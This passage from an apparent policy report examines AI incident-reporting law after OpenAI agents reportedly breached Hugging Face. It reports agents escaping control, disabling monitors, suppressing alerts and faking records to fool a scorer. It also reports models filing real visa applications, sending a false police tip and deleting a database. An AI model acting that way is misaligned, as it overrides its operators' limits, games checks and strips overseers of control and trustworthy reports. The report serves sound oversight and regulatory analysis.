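| Check a developer against its own framework | Shows whether the company reported the promised tests | Reasons for each ruling, and examples of the model's answers | No public finding against a developer |
| Demand information | Shows what is missing | Tells officials which records to ask for | California's subpoena to OpenAI, September 2026 |
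| Pursue a false statement | Supplies the statement | May supply evidence that it was false | California's lawsuit against OpenAI, November 2026 |
| Restrict a model | Seldom enough by itself | May show that the risk is unacceptable | No public case |

The EU has the strongest powers over models. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, tell a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the company if it refuses. California's SB 53 does not let officials take a model off the market, although a court can order a company to change its practices.

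Penalties for false statements could make system cards less informative, because a company that writes that it "cannot rule out" a danger is harder to prove wrong than one that gives a failure rate. SB 53 reduces this problem by excusing statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Regulators could reduce it further by requiring companies to report figures such as failure rates.

### California's case against OpenAI

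On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. He accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, a general law against unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices. *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Bonta wants civil penalties and a court order changing OpenAI's practices. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) adds that he wants the company to give up profits from the practices he considers risky. Press accounts mention no claim under SB 53, California's law for the AI industry.

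The case combines both kinds of evidence. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports Bonta's claim that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experimental tests under strict controls and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. The incident record is his evidence that the assurance was false. A court may also have to decide what the company knew when it gave the assurance. Some of OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs since May, but the company says its leaders did not grasp their significance.

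Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI in September, and the complaint describes the company's response as "a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. His office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the office says the scale of the problem remains unclear because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions. If that is right, the power to demand information is of limited use to a state that must sue to get a full answer.

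In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. It also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published. No court has tested the allegations.

### Why the breach was reported in Europe but not in California

According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by the AI governance think tank GovAI, California officials said that the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, whereas OpenAI notified the EU authorities. The outcomes differed because of a few words in each set of rules.

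SB 53 requires a report of any "critical safety incident", a term that covers four kinds of event. Two of them, stolen model weights and loss of control, count only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury, and nobody did in the breach. Another is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm from the breach was far below both thresholds.

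The fourth form is harder to dismiss. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) omits this form from its summary of the law. In small trials, some of OpenAI's agents faked records to try to fool a scorer. Their test was designed to provoke hacking, not deception, so the exception for tests probably did not apply. The officials' conclusion therefore seems to depend on whether about 700 agents attacking a company together showed a material increase in catastrophic risk, and a reasonable official could have decided that it did.

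Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called the gap a mistake.

The EU AI Act covers incidents that lead "directly or indirectly" to serious harm, including harm to property, so an incident can qualify even if nobody is injured. The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, and an attack that ran code on another company's production systems fits that description well.

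However, OpenAI's notification does not prove that it had a duty to notify. The AI Act's duties apply to models that a company has placed on the European market. Most of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, though a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released. A company unsure whether it has to report might sensibly do so anyway, but another might decide that it need not report a breach involving only unreleased models.

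Even a perfectly worded trigger would not have made the report early. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, so a five-day deadline would have expired on 25 July and California's 15-day deadline on 4 August. Because these deadlines run from discovery, a company that monitors its models badly gets longer to report. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, written by an executive of a security company, describes two delays in other incidents. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the false tip one of its models had sent to the Philadelphia police, and OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach there. Compulsory monitoring might have helped Anthropic notice the tip sooner, but a shorter reporting deadline would not have.

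OpenAI now supports such a requirement. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants SB 53 to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation. OpenAI's wording covers conduct that could bypass another party's security and compromise its confidential information. That describes the Hugging Face breach, but not the false tip or the visa applications that Anthropic's models filed on a government website, since neither involved a break-in. A rule based on that breach would again miss the next unusual incident. Governor Gavin Newsom's request is broader. In September he ordered state agencies to recommend, by 16 November, how to extend compulsory reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" and how to require outside evaluators at AI companies.

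### The federal practices of October 2026

The US government defines an incident more broadly than California does, but no law makes developers use its definition. On 16 October 2026, the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced agents. Under these practices, a control incident requires only that an agent's significant uninstructed actions compromise its operator's means of oversight or limits on the task. A near miss requires only an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of such an incident.

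Under this definition, a control incident doesn't have to hurt anyone or affect anyone outside the company. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the visa applications look like a control incident, because the model was told to use a practice form and went to the real one when the practice form failed to load. The forbidden internet access that OpenAI's staff saw in May would probably count as well, so a report could have been due almost eight weeks before OpenAI's announcement.

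"Uninstructed" excludes actions directed by the operator or by an adversary. If a criminal hides instructions in a web page and an agent obeys them, the practices count this as an instructed action, not a control incident. This distinction helps investigators, because a hijacked agent and a disobedient one need different remedies, but it does not help the victims, who suffer the same break-in either way. The TechRadar article criticizes the practices for being written for laboratories, although about half of the roughly 30 incidents disclosed by four companies between July and October reached an outside party.

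Several of the practices address weaknesses in how OpenAI and its investigators handled the July breach. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists these among the recommendations:

- Before restarting, check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. OpenAI had restarted its tests only four days before the attack on Hugging Face.
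- Preserve model weights, interim versions, logs and reasoning for as long as an investigation needs them. The outside investigators had almost no transcripts from May and June.
- Have people verify the key facts, and cross-check with a model from a different family. The investigators relied mostly on Sol, one of the models they were investigating.
- Notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if they were not its final target.

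According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, a company should first meet its legal reporting duties, then voluntarily send details of incidents and near misses to NIST and the NSA. Where appropriate, it should also tell the public as early as feasible.

Voluntary practices can still acquire legal force. The National Law Review article predicts that they will become a benchmark for whether a developer behaved reasonably. A plaintiff could then argue that a company was unreasonable to ignore the government's advice. That argument would be weaker against OpenAI's conduct in July, because the practices did not yet exist.

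NIST plans to revise its main incident-response guide, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and possibly a second would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. The second part would matter more for cases such as the visa forms, which a security team might not recognise as its responsibility.

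### The White House reporting process

The White House has been less clear about whether companies have to report. On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Within days, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, the task force declared that reporting incidents was a national security duty, not a voluntary step, but did not explain how the government would monitor compliance or what would happen to a company that did not report.

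NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports that the task force agreed at its first meeting, on 15 October, to develop a system for laboratories to notify the government of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues". It did not discuss new laws or rules. Hoefer writes that it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the process, and in early November he described the government as still building it. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the task force must also deliver a wider report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. That deadline falls around the beginning of February 2027 if the period runs from the announcement.

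A promise to report is more useful if somebody can check it. In September, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes internal controls and an independent external auditor. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Scott Kupor, the task force's vice chair, has suggested that auditors report to company boards while officials keep the ability to verify compliance. If the auditor reports only to the board, officials may not learn of a problem unless the board tells them.

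### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI argues that current laws do not reliably ensure that companies report serious incidents, that outsiders investigate them, or that the rest of the industry learns from them. It recommends that governments:

1. extend compulsory reporting to near misses;
2. cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
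4. require more reliable ways of tracing an agent to whoever runs it;
5. specify which data developers must preserve;
6. encourage early and candid reports by trying out safe harbours, which protect companies from some of the legal consequences of what they report;
7. make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The July breach is a good reason to cover internal models, preserve data and trace agents. Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing whose agents had carried it out, and OpenAI took four more days to discover that they were its own. Near-miss reporting, independent investigation and safe harbours are more difficult, because each could fail even if a government adopted it.

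### Near misses and the burden of reporting

Reporting near misses is difficult because there may be so many of them. Axios reported in September that companies and researchers were investigating tens of thousands of problematic actions by models. If 20,000 of them each needed a report that took two hours to write, the work would occupy about 20 people full-time for a year. The largest developers could afford the staff, but a small state office would struggle to read all the reports and might miss the few that mattered.

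A better rule would require individual reports only for the more serious cases, such as an agent reaching a third party's system, obtaining a credential it should not have, or disabling a monitor. For less serious failures, companies could regularly report the total and the number of runs in which the failure was possible.

The Eurasia Review opinion article *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* proposes a short standard incident record. It would state the agent's assignment and tools, what it did beyond the assignment, how the company detected and contained it, any effect on others, and the conditions under which work resumed. It would separate what the agent did from theories about what it intended, which is particularly useful when the intent is disputed. OpenAI and its outside investigators agreed on most of what the agents did in July but disagreed about why, and a regulator could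 have acted on the agreed facts without waiting for that disagreement to be resolved.

### Who investigates

OpenAI set the limits of the outside inquiry into the July breach. GovAI notes that the EU's rules do not require an independent external investigation, so they would not have changed this.

An investigator with legal powers could choose the questions and demand the records. These powers would be most useful where a company has the strongest reason to withhold information. Bonta's complaint, for example, cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. An outsider would want to know how long this had gone on and what the monitors had missed.

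There are too few qualified people to investigate every incident, and some of them also do paid work for the companies. A government could start with a handful of cases a year and publish the test it uses to choose them. "Sufficiently serious" is too vague, because companies and officials would argue over it while evidence disappeared. A simpler test would be whether an AI, without being instructed to, compromised an outsider's system or disabled a safety monitor. This would cover the Hugging Face breach without requiring anyone to estimate catastrophic risk.

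### Candour against liability

A candid report lists what failed, when staff noticed and what they knew. Hoefer observes that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. California's lawsuit shows the risk, since Bonta relies partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, including the disabled monitors and a later research report on how hard its models are becoming to supervise. Lawyers at other companies have probably noticed that disclosures can be used this way.

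A simple calculation, with invented figures, shows the size of the problem. Suppose a company expects an incident to cost it $10 million in legal claims if it reports it. If it stays silent, there is a 20 per cent chance that someone finds out, and it then pays the same claims plus a fine, F. Reporting is cheaper only if

10 < 0.2 × (10 + F)

so the fine would have to exceed $40 million. With California's maximum of $1 million for a single violation, silence costs $2.2 million on average and reporting costs $10 million. The government could raise the fine or improve the chance of detection. It could also offer a safe harbour. If that reduced the cost of reporting to $2 million, reporting would be slightly cheaper even with the small fine.

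The safe harbour could let a company run a reckless test, report the damage promptly and leave the victims uncompensated. Protection should therefore cover the report but not the conduct it describes. Under American aviation law, for example, people suing for damages cannot use the official accident investigators' report in court, but they can gather their own evidence. For AI, a government could stop plaintiffs from using a promptly filed report as evidence. Courts could still consider the logs, the victims' claims and any deliberate concealment. A company that filed a false or incomplete report would lose the protection.

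Protecting reports would not remove a company's fear of helping its opponents, since a lawyer could learn from even a protected report which logs to ask for. That is a good reason to follow GovAI's advice and run a trial first. The trial could begin with near misses, which usually have no victims whose claims the protection might weaken. A workshop presentation published by NIST, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), separates formal reports to an authority from the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers and governments. Companies could share near misses through that exchange with names removed, and report incidents that harm outsiders to a regulator that can impose penalties.

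Secrecy is an easier problem than liability. A full report might describe a method of attack that still works, or contain personal data. Regulators can receive those details in confidence and publish a summary of what happened, who was affected, what the investigation could not establish and what has changed. They should do this for each serious incident, because a customer cannot learn from a yearly anonymised total like California's whether a product has been repaired.

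### Open models and smaller developers

All three laws in the table base the duty to report mainly on how much computing power was used to train a model. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that this criterion misses much of the danger from agents, which also depends on how independently they act, what tools they have and where they run. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers demonstrated that a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads could run on models anyone can download, so its builder would not need to train one.

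Open models also make reporting harder, because the developer has no logs of what a model does on other people's machines and so cannot report it. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting duties throughout the supply chain, including for businesses that deploy agents. When PocketOS's database was deleted, for example, PocketOS knew immediately, while the company that trained the model might have learned of it only from the news.

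The argument against wider duties is their cost. Eurasia Review warns that if only the largest laboratories can afford to meet a standard, smaller teams will be less able to find and share dangerous failures. A burdensome duty might also discourage small companies from keeping logs that would reveal an incident. But most of this burden comes from audits, protected records and long investigations, and a small company needs none of these to report that an agent has deleted a customer's files.

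The duty to report incidents could depend on what an agent can do. A business whose agent can spend money, change live systems or contact strangers would have to fill in a one-page form when the agent seriously exceeded its instructions, but a business whose chatbot only answers questions would not. Large developers would still have to provide full model reports and accept outside audits, because only they can test a new model before anyone else has it. Smaller firms would need a form that is free to file, a single place to send it and protection for honest mistakes, or most would probably never report anything.
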